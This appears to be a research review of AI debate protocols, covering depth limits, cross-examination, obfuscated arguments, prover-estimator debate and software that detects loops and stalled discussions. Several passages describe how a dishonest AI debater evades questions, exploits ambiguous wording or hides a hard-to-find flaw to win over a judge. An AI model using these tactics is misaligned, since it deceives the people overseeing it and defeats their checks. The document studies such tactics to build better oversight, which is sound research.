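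Finishing a play also does not settle whether the formula is valid, meaning true whatever its parts stand for. The encyclopedia gives the example "P, and if P then P". If the opponent challenges "if P then P", the proponent wins, because this part is always true. But the opponent would have won by asking for P, because the proponent may not assert P unless the opponent has asserted it first. A formula is valid only if the proponent can win whatever the opponent does. Some logicians, including Walter Felscher, allow infinite plays and study these winning strategies directly. A limit on repetition guarantees that an AI debate about a given set of claims will produce a winner, but that side may have won only because the other chose a bad question.

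### Disputes about the rules

If a debate has a rule against stalling, one debater can accuse the other of breaking it, the other can deny it, and they may then spend their remaining time arguing about the accusation. Krabbe (2002), in *Metadialogues*, calls a dialogue about another dialogue a *metadialogue* and gives an example from Plato. Socrates asks Protagoras to keep his answers short, and Protagoras asks who is to decide how short they should be. Someone proposes an umpire, but Socrates objects that nobody is wiser than Protagoras. They eventually agree to take turns asking the questions, with the audience acting as umpire.

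Krabbe proposes rules for such disputes. A player who thinks the other has made an illegal move may challenge it, but must then prove that it was illegal. If the challenge succeeds, the other player withdraws the move and pays the costs of the metadialogue. If it fails, the move stands, and the challenger pays the costs and must return to the original debate.

These rules discourage frivolous accusations but don't guarantee that the dialogue ends. The players can also challenge moves in the metadialogue, which opens a dispute about the dispute, and so on without limit. Penalizing the loser doesn't solve this, because a player who is about to lose can start a dispute at the next level before the loss becomes clear. Krabbe's only advice to someone facing such an opponent is to abandon the dialogue. An honest debater can't easily do that during training, because leaving would probably mean losing.

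Mackenzie avoided the regress by not allowing debate about whether a move was legal. If a player makes an illegal move, the other has to object, and the players then remove it. This works when the rules are precise enough for everyone to see that a move breaks them. Krabbe also considers a top level at which nobody may challenge a ruling, and thinks this seems dogmatic for people but "may work for machines".

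In an AI debate, the judge or a program could make the final ruling. A program could apply Prakken's relevance rule without evaluating any arguments if it had a record of which earlier move each new one answered. Debaters who write in ordinary language may not make these links clear. If the opponent asks whether the tests' author is reliable and the defender replies by discussing the testing budget, someone has to decide whether that was an answer. The defender could argue that a well-funded author is more likely to be reliable, and the opponent could call the reply a change of subject.

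## How do debate protocols for AI systems keep an exchange finite?

Designers of AI debates have mostly avoided disputes about when to stop by fixing the length in advance, as Irving and colleagues did in their 2018 proposal, "AI safety via debate". Under that proposal, a debater can also resign early if no further statement seems likely to change the judge's mind. The judge can't end the debate early, because later statements may matter. For example, a judge choosing between vacations in Alaska and Bali who stopped after hearing that Bali is warmer would miss the objection that their passport won't arrive in time.

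A limit makes every debate finite, but the judge still has to learn enough before the debate reaches it.

### Why a short debate can be enough

In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a million. She also has to say how many there are below 500,000, and the judge can subtract to get her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

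The debate has followed one path through a tree with a million endpoints. That path is good evidence about the whole tree because Bob was looking for a mistake and could choose the direction at every step. If Alice told the truth throughout, no path would have let him win.

The same method shortens debates about long chains of reasoning. In each round, one debater states the conclusion reached halfway along the remaining chain, and the other chooses which half to dispute, so a chain of a million steps also needs about 20 rounds. This works only if the chain has an end, because an endless regress has no halfway point.

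In theory, debates can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve, however long it took, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. The time the judge needs is limited in the same way. But the result assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy, not a forecast.

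Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of the transcript a judge has to read. In one of their protocols, a debater writes out every step of a computation and the opponent points to a single wrong step. If there are a million steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn which step the opponent chose and three more to check it. They also prove that if the judge would never read a particular round, whatever the question, a designer can delete it without changing which side can force a win. The honest debater imagines some reply in the missing round and continues from there.

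Padding does no harm in this model because the judge is a fixed program that reads only what it needs. Human judges, however, get tired, and language models that judge debates can be swayed by text they should ignore.

### What human debaters did

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 in which people played both the debaters and the judge. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes.

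The early debates were in free text, and they did not work reliably even when capable, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. In one, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if an iceberg's density were uneven. The dishonest debater stalled by pretending not to understand, then asked a new question. Debaters also tended to restate the most persuasive part of their case in slightly different words instead of identifying exactly where they disagreed. Judges struggled to track which objections still needed an answer.

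Strong play was supposed to prevent evasion. In their holiday example, Irving and colleagues say that an advocate for Alaska who suddenly recommends Hawaii should lose, because abandoning an argument amounts to admitting defeat. The human judges did not punish evasion consistently.

Barnes and colleagues tried several stricter formats, including formal styles of argument and commitments made in advance, but these exposed another problem with ambiguity. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but the water spills over only if the total displacement of ice and air increases. When the opponent questioned one step, the debater could choose the meaning that made that step true. Explaining the trick took more space and attention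 than the honest opponent could count on, and the same ambiguity would make the argument hard to draw as a graph.

### Rules that narrow the dispute

The revised rules divide a debate into rounds and deal with these faults separately.

| Rule | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|
| Both debaters write at the same time. Each makes an argument of two to four claims, in at most 250 characters. | Winning by volume or by speaking last |
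| Each debater may object to the other's argument, also in 250 characters. The other must concede or challenge each objection. | Ignoring an awkward question |
| One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The winner of the final round wins the debate. | Drawing attention away from a weak point, or restating a strong one |
| A depth limit caps the number of times the debate can narrow. | Narrowing without end |
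| A debater can cross-examine a copy of the opponent, taken at the moment when the opponent made an earlier statement. | Changing what a claim means |

Recursion means narrowing a debate to one disputed sub-claim. In Barnes and colleagues' worked example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater says eight. They next debate the number of primes up to 10, which the dishonest debater says is five and the honest debater says is four. The dishonest debater then claims that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". It isn't clear whether this range includes 5, so the honest debater asks a copy of the opponent, which says that it excludes 5. The only prime left in the range is 7, so the judge can see that the claim is false. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater could have objected that the smaller claims no longer implied the larger one.

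Cross-examination works because the copy of the opponent hasn't seen the later debate and doesn't know which answer will be convenient. The questioner can ask the same question about ten times and show the judge the most useful answer, so an opponent who answers inconsistently is likely to be caught. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes none of the judge's time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that a debater could erase an AI opponent's memory of the current context before asking it to commit to an answer.

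Human debaters can't be copied, so in one version, a debater who got an unexpected answer could go back to the earlier round and replay the debate from there. This rule was meant to prevent evasion, but a debater who expected to lose could keep going back and stop the debate from advancing, so Barnes and colleagues had to rely on good faith. They found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but these fall well short of showing that it meets the 90% target.

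### A limit can end a debate without settling it

A depth limit doesn't detect circular support. In the patch example, the debate could return in three steps to the original question of whether the patch is safe. With a limit of three, the judge would then have to decide that question.

A limit can also be too low for an honest argument. Suppose the debaters disagree about a program with a million lines of code, and each round halves the part in dispute. Twenty rounds would bring them to a single line, but after five they would still be arguing about 31,250 lines, and the judge would have to guess or favor the debater who sounded better. A higher limit gives the honest debater more room but also gives a dishonest one more chances to steer the debate in an unhelpful direction. Barnes and colleagues made their tests harder by letting the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue, although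 they later deducted points from debaters' scores for such choices.

A debate can also end early when no challenged objections remain. The judge is then told to assume that the conceded objections were probably valid and that the remaining claims have no obvious faults. Barnes and colleagues doubted that this was right. A debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise even a weak objection if it has a better chance than that. The honest debater may concede it if contesting it looks riskier than letting it stand, so a concession doesn't prove that the objection was valid.

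The judge could declare a draw whenever the disputed point was still unresolved, but a dishonest debater with a losing case would then have a reason to create confusion. In preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, debates that allowed draws also did no better than training without a critic.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In one of OpenAI's physics debates, Barnes played both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the water had to travel equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

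In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that there is a flaw, but finding it would take more computation than either can manage. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats such arguments as the main way debate could fail to give the answer a full examination would give.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical example. A quick test can show that the product of two very large primes is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that such a product is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these ten claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. Whichever range the honest debater picks, the dishonest debater divides it into ten smaller ranges.

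Tests for loops detect no problem here because the argument is finite, no claim supports itself, and every round deals with a new, smaller range. Each move also answers the previous one, so Prakken's relevance rule would allow it.

Choosing at random is a poor way to find the flaw. If each round has ten sub-claims and only one is false, the chance of picking the false one five times in a row is one in 100,000. Random choice can fail even when there are many errors. Barnes and colleagues describe a dishonest debater who overstates a count and spreads the error evenly over the range being counted. Each time the honest debater picks half of the range, about half of the remaining errors are left in the other half. Starting from 1,000 errors, the expected number remaining after 20 halvings is about 0.001.

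Under OpenAI's rules, an argument stands if the opponent can't show a flaw in it, so a dishonest debater can win with a flawed argument when the flaw is too hard to find. Reversing the rule would let a dishonest debater defeat any long, honest argument by claiming that it contains a mistake somewhere.

*Doubly-efficient debate*, which some of the same researchers introduced in 2024, avoids the problem by giving up recursion, which was attractive because it let debaters expand only the part in dispute. The debater instead has to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a software change, this would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. An honest debater with limited computing power can win, but only on questions where someone can write out the complete argument.

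### Putting probabilities on the pieces

Prover-estimator debate is still recursive but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the prover Alice and the estimator Bob.

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false sub-claims.
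4. Alice chooses a sub-claim on which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They split that sub-claim in the same way. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judgement settles the last one.

Alice scores by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, including inconsistencies between one round and the next. Her score adds up over the rounds. If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins.

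In the example about prime numbers, suppose that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. Bob can say that exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a range without a factor, which is likely, Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that range into ten, his next estimates can be off by only one point. Alice earns very little, even though Bob never finds the factor.

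An honest debater, Alice, must be able to beat an opponent, Bob, who doubts everything. She follows the sub-claims on which his estimates are furthest from the truth. Eventually he must either give accurate estimates, which contradict his earlier ones, or face human judgement.

This works only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors about the sub-claims can't cause a large error about the main claim. A split is stable with parameter ρ if an error chance of at most ε on each sub-claim keeps the error chance on the main claim to at most ρ × ε. Suppose the main claim is that a majority of 90 studies report that a drug works, and 60 of them do. At least 15 of those 60, or a quarter, would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. A 25% chance of error on each favourable study can therefore be enough to overturn the claim with certainty, so ρ is 4.

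When ten sub-claims all have to be true, ρ is 10. Bob can then reject a true claim completely by taking only ten points off each sub-claim, just as he did with the false claim about the prime. Alice can show that he is slightly wrong about one sub-claim, but her reward for this may be smaller than her earlier loss. The protocol rejects both true and false arguments like this because it can't distinguish them. Because mathematical sub-claims often depend on every step, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for them and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

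The July 2026 version corrects the definition of stability. An earlier version used conditional probabilities (the probability of one sub-claim given the answers to others), which led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each sub-claim. With this change, an honest prover that has a stable argument and can answer all the sub-claims can expect a positive score against any estimator. An honest estimator can avoid losing on average against a dishonest prover, even when the argument is unstable.

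However, the estimator may need a lot of computing power. The bound on its computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and more than a billion for ten, so small splits are better in theory.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt?

The estimator's advantage resembles the caution of the grounded semantics, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't make this comparison. The grounded semantics accepts a claim only if its defence ends in arguments that nobody attacks. Both approaches put the burden of proof on the side making the claim, so both reject some true claims. In the two-logs example, the estimator could give each log a 50% chance of being reliable. The prover would have trouble showing that either figure was wrong without something like the maintenance record.

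The grounded semantics accepts any claim that nobody attacks, so if nobody can object to any particular range in the example about primes, all ten claims count as established. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator can doubt each claim a little without saying what is wrong with any of them. This is why the protocol can resist an obfuscated argument that a graph of attacks would miss. It also makes the protocol harsher on long proofs, because small doubts about many steps can add up, while the number of unattacked steps makes no difference under the grounded semantics.

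*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a successor from October 2026, makes this caution an explicit rule. Alice again splits a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can either show that the split is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or choose a sub-claim for the next round. A human judge decides the last sub-claim.

Suppose Alice says two-thirds of the papers on a topic support her claim, but fewer than half do. Then at least a quarter of the papers she relies on do not support it, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one by picking at random. If the same holds at every level, he has at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching a lie in a three-round debate. About 190 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching it at least once. With 99 papers at each level, checking everything would mean examining 970,299 endpoints. If Alice had claimed only 50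 of the 99 papers, Bob could win by pointing out that a single mistake could overturn her majority.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, which rewards honesty on average over many questions, the newer protocol gives its guarantee for each question. Honest play is also the best strategy in the newer protocol, whatever the opponent does. The paper proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts. But most individual debates in the example would miss the lie, so a single win for Alice would be weak evidence that she was right.

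### What the experiments have tested

Most recent experiments keep debates finite by allowing only two or three turns. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested answers alone, answers with a critique, and answers with a critique and a rebuttal. It imitated the effect of training by generating many answers and favouring those the judge scored highest. On coding problems, this made answers less accurate when there was no critic, because the judge preferred some wrong answers. Adding a critic removed this loss of accuracy. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on coding problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs.

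Arcadia Alignment's main results covered only 28 questions. Each question required about 52,500 calls to the debating model, at a cost of roughly $500, and the number of calls multiplies with every extra turn. Deep debates are therefore expensive to study, and Arcadia Alignment left protocols that split claims recursively to future work.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (one to eight billion parameters) to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. They describe their experiment as the first complete test of the protocol. The models failed to learn to play it. The smallest model's accuracy as an estimator stayed at around 60%, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate after training, the estimator gave every sub-claim a probability close to 50%, even though it could see the passage.

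Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the theory. Their models were small, their debates were shallow, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. They also trained the estimator to match a stronger model's verdicts, whereas in the original protocol the estimator is a competitor that gains whatever the prover loses. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether the protocol would work with stronger models.

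The sample debate shows a practical problem with recursion. Its first sub-claim did not properly represent the original claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The theory assumes that someone can check whether each split into sub-claims is valid. Without that check, a debate can finish on time with a correct verdict on a claim unrelated to the original question.

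## Do language models argue in circles, and can software tell?

Language models often repeat themselves, but there is little direct evidence of how often they argue in circles as the patch's defender did, with a claim that ends up supporting itself. Recent studies have instead counted repeated text, repeated claims and discussions that fail to settle. Software can measure these without working out which statement supports which. The measures catch only some circular arguments, and they also flag a good deal of legitimate argument.

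### Loops inside one model's reasoning

The clearest loops occur when a model works on a problem alone. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and sometimes they get stuck repeating the same steps. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke this. Some ask for long calculations, such as a square root to hundreds of decimal places. Others are logical paradoxes, or puzzles that require a model to keep track of many steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi.

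Two kinds of loop appeared. In a *numerical loop*, the model repeats a string of digits. In a *statement loop*, it repeats whole sentences, often ones that introduce a new attempt at the problem.

| Models tested | Problems with a numerical loop | Problems with a statement loop |
|---|---|---|
| 12 open reasoning models | 9–30% | 4–45% |
| 8 open models without reasoning training | 14–25% | 0–3% |
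| 6 commercial models, each with and without extended reasoning | 4–19% | 0–5% |

These are older models, and LoopBench's instructions forbid them to skip any step, which makes loops more likely. On two established sets of hard questions, no model looped on more than 10% of the problems.

Duan and colleagues call both kinds of loop circular reasoning, because the repeated text leads the model to produce the same text again. This is a different fault from circular support, since a model that writes "But maybe I can try another way" forty times is not offering the sentence as a reason for itself. The patch argument goes round only once and uses different words at each step, so a program that looks for repeated text would not detect the circularity.

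Statement loops tend to begin when a model can't solve a problem but keeps trying. Sentences that start with "But" or "Wait" become more frequent, and the model gives these words unusual weight when it chooses what to write next. Once a loop begins, the model relies heavily on its most recent text, which is now mostly repetition, and this makes more repetition likely. Adding randomness to the choice of words made loops less common but did not eliminate them.

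Models start repeating meaning before they repeat words. To show this, Duan and colleagues recorded a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it writes), averaged them for each sentence, and sorted the sentences into 200 groups with similar activations. In the example they plot, from a 14-billion-parameter model, the text began to cycle through the same few groups while the sentences were still worded differently. Word-for-word repetition started later.

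A single example can't show how regular this pattern is, but an early-warning system built on the same idea worked on eight models. A classifier gives each sentence a score x, which is higher when the activations resemble those in known loops. The system then keeps a running total S:

S(i) = max(0, S(i − 1) + x(i) − r)

Here r is the average score in transcripts without loops. The system gives a warning when S stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row, so it responds to a sustained change but not to one odd sentence. Suppose that r is 0.2, the threshold is 0.5 and the system requires two sentences in a row. If four sentences score 0.5, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, the total S after each one is 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.1, and the system gives a warning at the fourth sentence.

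Depending on the model, the system caught between 64% and 76% of statement loops before the text began to repeat, an average of 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also gave false alarms on 24% to 34% of the transcripts without loops. A version that gave a warning as soon as the total crossed the threshold caught a few more loops, but its false alarm rate rose to between 40% and 62%.

These tests used about as many looping transcripts as normal ones, and false alarms matter more when loops are rare. On one of the better models, the system caught 74% of loops and raised false alarms on 24% of normal transcripts. If 50 out of 1,000 transcripts contained a loop, those rates would produce 37 correct warnings and 228 false ones, so only about one warning in seven would be right. Such a warning might justify a closer look at a transcript, but not a penalty.

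The system also needs access to the model's activations. A laboratory training its own debaters has this access, but a judge who reads only the transcript does not.

### Discussions that fail to settle

A discussion between several models can stall without any model looping. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 7,300 attempts by teams of models to answer questions or write code. In a typical run, three, five or seven models answered separately, then read each other's answers and explanations and revised their own. They stopped when they all agreed or reached a round limit.

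Of the debates, 24.3% ended after one round and 36.7% ran for five or more. Most debates that didn't involve code were limited to five rounds, so the second figure doesn't show how long the models would have continued. Debates that ended after one round produced the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer ones. The longer discussion may not have caused the errors, since models are more likely to agree at once on easy questions.

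Pitre and colleagues used language models to label the faults in 3,211 failed debates that lasted more than one round. In 26% of them, the group kept switching or splitting between answers without finding evidence that settled the matter. Premature agreement was much more common, at 60%. It appeared in only 20% of another 500 debates that ended with the right answer. Ending debates sooner would therefore make premature agreement worse.

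These teams were trying to agree, whereas the sides in an AI debate are fixed. Debaters who must defend opposing answers can't agree too soon, though a panel of judges can. Fixed sides also remove some of the signs that software could use to spot trouble. Pitre and colleagues trained a program to predict certain faults one round before they began. It used features such as which models had changed their answers, whether any had changed back, and how confident they claimed to be, but it didn't read the arguments. It caught 70% of the cases in which a disagreement was never resolved on its merits, but only 52% of its warnings were right, in a sample where 45% of debates had the fault. A language model that read the arguments caught only 33%. Since debaters with fixed sides never change their answers, such a program would have to follow the judges' opinions instead.

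Debates can also wander away from the problem they were meant to solve, which Becker and colleagues (2026) call *problem drift*. According to Pitre and colleagues, this work introduced DRIFTJudge to detect drift and DRIFTPolicy to give the models feedback about it. In Pitre and colleagues' own data, after a group began switching between answers, a model misread the question in 10.4% of cases, about 1.4 times the rate in comparable debates without switching. They don't claim that the switching caused the misreading.

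Drift and circling require different checks. Checking for drift means comparing each turn with the original question, while checking for repetition means comparing it with earlier turns. A debater who moves from the patch's tests to the testing budget and then to the company's history may never repeat a claim, so a repetition check would miss the drift. A circular argument may easily pass the drift check because it keeps returning to the question.

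### Polite loops and what broke a deadlock

*Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (Nakatsu and Wang, 2026) describes *polite loops*, in which an agent makes a fluent, relevant offer, is rejected, and makes the same offer again in new words. Nakatsu and Wang tested a team of three Gemini 2.5 Pro agents that tried to sell research services to a simulated executive. A language model wrote the executive's replies, but a program with fixed rules looked for certain phrases to decide whether to accept each offer.

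Without special instructions, the team fell into a polite loop in all five runs, and a loop detector stopped each run after four messages. Nakatsu and Wang then added written rules about how to present the offer and another model to set the strategy. The executive accepted the first message in three of ten runs. In the other seven, the team fell into the same loop and never got out. The detector kept the agents from sending more messages, but it didn't help them find a better one.

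A second experiment produced a different deadlock. The executive insisted that the agents follow a link to a non-disclosure agreement, although their rules forbade them to do so. In five runs, the software stopped the conversation as soon as it detected the deadlock, and none of the runs succeeded. In another five, it deleted the agents' record of the conversation and sent a message the researchers had written in advance, and all five succeeded.

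This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the five unsuccessful runs ended at detection and gave the agents no chance to escape. The researchers, who work for the companies behind the system, also knew the acceptance rules and wrote the message to satisfy them. Deleting the record can't have made the difference, because the message didn't depend on the record, the deletion didn't affect the executive's own memory, and the run ended with the executive's reply.

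In five more runs, a model tried to write the rescue message. All five attempts failed an automatic check for the required phrases, so the software sent the prepared message instead. A model reviewing the attempts had approved four of them. A prepared message can break a deadlock when somebody already knows what the other side will accept. A judge in the two-logs example has no such message, but software could still detect the stall and prompt the judge to ask for new evidence.

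### A score for returning to earlier claims

Lai measured repetition in debates with fixed sides, which are closer to AI debate. The 426 debates covered 71 motions from university debating championships, each debated in English, Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 took part in every debate. Two argued for the motion and two against, over eight turns of four or five sentences each. For a given motion, each model kept the same role in all six languages, so a change of speaker could not cause differences between languages.

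Another model extracted up to four claims from each turn. An *embedding model* then turned each claim into a long list of numbers, so that claims with similar meanings get similar lists. The *cosine similarity* of two lists is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Prior-argument similarity gives each new claim c its highest cosine similarity to any claim c′ from an earlier turn, whichever side made it:

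r(c) = the maximum of cos(c, c′) over all earlier claims c′

The score for a turn with n claims is the average of their results:

score = (r(c₁) + r(c₂) + … + r(cₙ)) / n

Suppose that three claims have already appeared in the debate about the patch, and the defender's next turn contains two more. With invented similarities, the calculation looks like this:

| New claim | "The tests are adequate" | "The patch crashed a server" | "The tests' author is careless" | Highest |
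|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The testing was thorough enough" | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| "An independent audit approved the patch" | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The turn scores (0.90 + 0.44) / 2 = 0.67, which is close to the average of 0.66 in Lai's English debates with the main embedding model. This score doesn't show that one claim repeats an earlier one while the other offers independent evidence. A debater could therefore lower the score of a repetitive turn by adding a new claim, even an irrelevant one. Scores also tend to rise during a debate because there are more earlier claims to match.

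The score can detect when a circular argument returns to its starting point. If the defender says that the tests' author is reliable because the patch is safe, the claim that the patch is safe will closely match the opening claim. But it would match just as closely if the defender were only summing up. To distinguish the two, a program must extract support relations from the text and check whether the claim was used as a reason. The score also misses the argument that the intruder came on Monday or Tuesday, which begs the question without repeating anything.

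### How well the score matches human judgement

To test the score, Lai had people compare 200 claims in English and Chinese, each with an earlier claim from the same debate. They labelled the later claim as new, related in topic, a partial repetition or extension, or a substantive repetition. Two annotators chose exactly the same label for 83% of the pairs, so the task was reasonably clear.

Three automatic methods then scored the same pairs. The first was the cosine similarity described above. The second was a *cross-encoder*, a model that reads both claims together instead of turning each into numbers separately. The third was a language model given the two claims and the annotators' instructions.

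| Method | Rank correlation with human labels | Chance of ranking a substantive repetition above another pair |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.195 | 64% |
| Cross-encoder | 0.255 | 65% |
| Language model as judge | 0.553 | 81% |

A rank correlation of 1 means two methods put the pairs in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. In the last column, guessing would give 50%. Cosine similarity is therefore only slightly informative about any single pair. The cross-encoder was little better, which suggests reading the claims together doesn't solve the problem.

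The language model ranked the pairs much better, but its labels matched the final human labels for only 9 of the 200 pairs. It labelled 167 pairs as new, although the human labels put none in that category, and it labelled 3 as substantive repetitions, compared with 39 in the human labels. A designer could use the model's ranking to choose which pairs a person should check first, but a rule that penalised only the pairs the model labelled as repetition would rarely apply.

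Rebuttals are one reason for the weak agreement. "The tests are adequate" and "the tests are not adequate, because they skipped old servers" share a topic and most of their words, so they may get a high similarity even though the second contradicts the first. In one of Lai's English debates, a speaker repeated the other side's point about flexibility to challenge it. The pair had a similarity of 0.705, and both annotators labelled it a partial repetition or extension. They were right that the idea had come up before, but debaters are supposed to respond to the other side's points.

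Such cases are common among the highest-scoring pairs. Lai took 200 pairs from the top tenth of scores in the English and Chinese debates and had a language model classify the later claim in each pair. It classified 35% as rebuttals, 36.5% as refinements or extensions, and 28.5% as redundant. A person checked 20 of these labels, so the percentages are approximate. But if they are roughly right, most of the claims that a high-score filter would catch are legitimate.

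The errors would also affect the two sides unevenly. A debater who ignores the opponent and keeps inventing reasons would get low scores, while one who answers each point directly would get higher ones. An honest debater has to find exactly where the opponent's argument fails, which usually means returning to something the opponent has said.

### The same debate in another language

The score depends on the language of the debate and on the embedding model. This table shows how far each language's average score was above or below the English average.

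| Embedding model | Arabic | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.018 | −0.010 | +0.047 |
| Multilingual-E5-large | +0.039 | +0.026 | +0.027 | +0.021 | +0.053 |
| LaBSE | +0.029 | +0.058 | +0.065 | +0.083 | +0.047 |

Changing the embedding model reversed the result for four of the five languages. Only Chinese scored above English with all three embedding models, and this held for each of the four debating models. Lai then translated the Chinese debates on 30 motions into English and scored them again. With the main embedding model, BGE-M3, the gap between Chinese and English shrank from 0.047 to 0.009. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the language or how the embedding model represents it, rather than from the arguments. A smaller difference remained when Lai compared the translated debates with English ones that had been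 translated into Chinese and back, so translation errors probably don't explain everything.

Even a gap of 0.047 has a large effect near the top of the scale. With BGE-M3, 13.7% of Chinese claims scored in the top tenth for the two languages combined, compared with 6.3% of English claims. The model that classified the highest-scoring pairs labelled 40% of the English ones redundant but only 17% of the Chinese ones. Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate of the effect of a single cut-off. It would catch redundant claims at about the same rate in both languages, roughly 2.5% of all English claims and 2.3% of all Chinese ones. But it would also wrongly flag about 11.4% of all Chinese claims, three times the English figure of 3.8%.

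Lai combines the scores with the human labels and estimates that substantive repetition is about five percentage points more common in the Chinese debates. But this estimate assumes that a given score means the same thing in both languages, and the human labels alone showed no clear difference. Anyone using the score would at least need a separate cut-off for each language, checked against people's judgements.

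### Why a high score is not a reason to stop

The similarity score for a whole debate gives some indication of its quality. Lai had a language model that had not taken part in the debates rate 284 of them from 1 to 10. Debates that scored 0.01 higher on similarity received ratings about 0.16 points lower for the development of the argument and 0.10 points lower for final quality. The score might therefore be used to end a debate once it gets high, on the assumption that the debaters have run out of things to say.

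Lai rejects this use of the score after testing it on 20 motions. The same model rated each debate after four, six and eight turns. The average rating for final quality was already about 8.2 after four turns, and the ratings showed no improvement after later turns. Four turns may be enough, or the rating scale may have left too little room to show improvement. Either way, the early similarity scores did not reliably predict which debates would benefit from continuing. According to Lai, a usable stopping rule would need more motions, several judges and an estimate of how much is lost by stopping too soon.

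Lowering the similarity score also didn't always make a debate better. When Lai told the models to include at least one new argument, example or consideration in every turn, similarity fell by about the same amount in English and Chinese. In English, ratings rose by 0.70 points for engagement with the other side and by 0.76 for final quality. In Chinese, they rose by 0.10 and 0.27, too little to distinguish from chance.

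Stopping a debate at a high score could also remove its most important turn. The opponent's best reply may well score high if it is a direct rebuttal. Ending the debate there would prevent the defender from answering, and excluding the turn would hide the objection from the judge.

### Stopping when the judges settle

*Adaptive stopping* tracks the judges' verdicts instead of the arguments. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven copies of a language model discuss tasks such as deciding which of two answers was better. There were no separate debaters, so each copy gave a verdict, read the others' reasons and could then change its verdict, for up to ten rounds.

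After each round, the researchers counted how many of the seven verdicts on each question were correct. They fitted a mixture of two distributions to these counts, which allowed one peak for groups that were mostly right and another for groups that were mostly wrong. From the fitted curve, they estimated the share of verdicts at or below each level of accuracy and compared it with the previous round's estimate. The discussion stopped when this share changed by no more than five percentage points at every level for two rounds in a row.

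This rule saved computing time by ending discussions after two to eight rounds, and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the result after all ten. It would need changes before it could control an AI debate, however. The rule counts correct verdicts, so it can be applied only where the answers are already known. It also combines results from many questions, so if ten groups changed from right to wrong while ten others changed from wrong to right, the curve would stay the same.

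A designer could instead track the votes for each debater in a single debate and stop when they no longer changed. This would remove the need for known answers, but stable votes wouldn't show that the verdict was right. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, groups often became unanimous within two rounds, with all seven copies either right or wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, one small model's verdicts settled after five rounds with most of them wrong. Their accuracy was 41.5%, and five more rounds raised it by only 0.1 points.

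Confidence is no better a guide to whether an answer is right. The models that Pitre and colleagues studied became more confident as their discussions went on, and their confidence rose more when the final answer was wrong (by 10.5 points out of 100) than when it was right (by 5.5 points).

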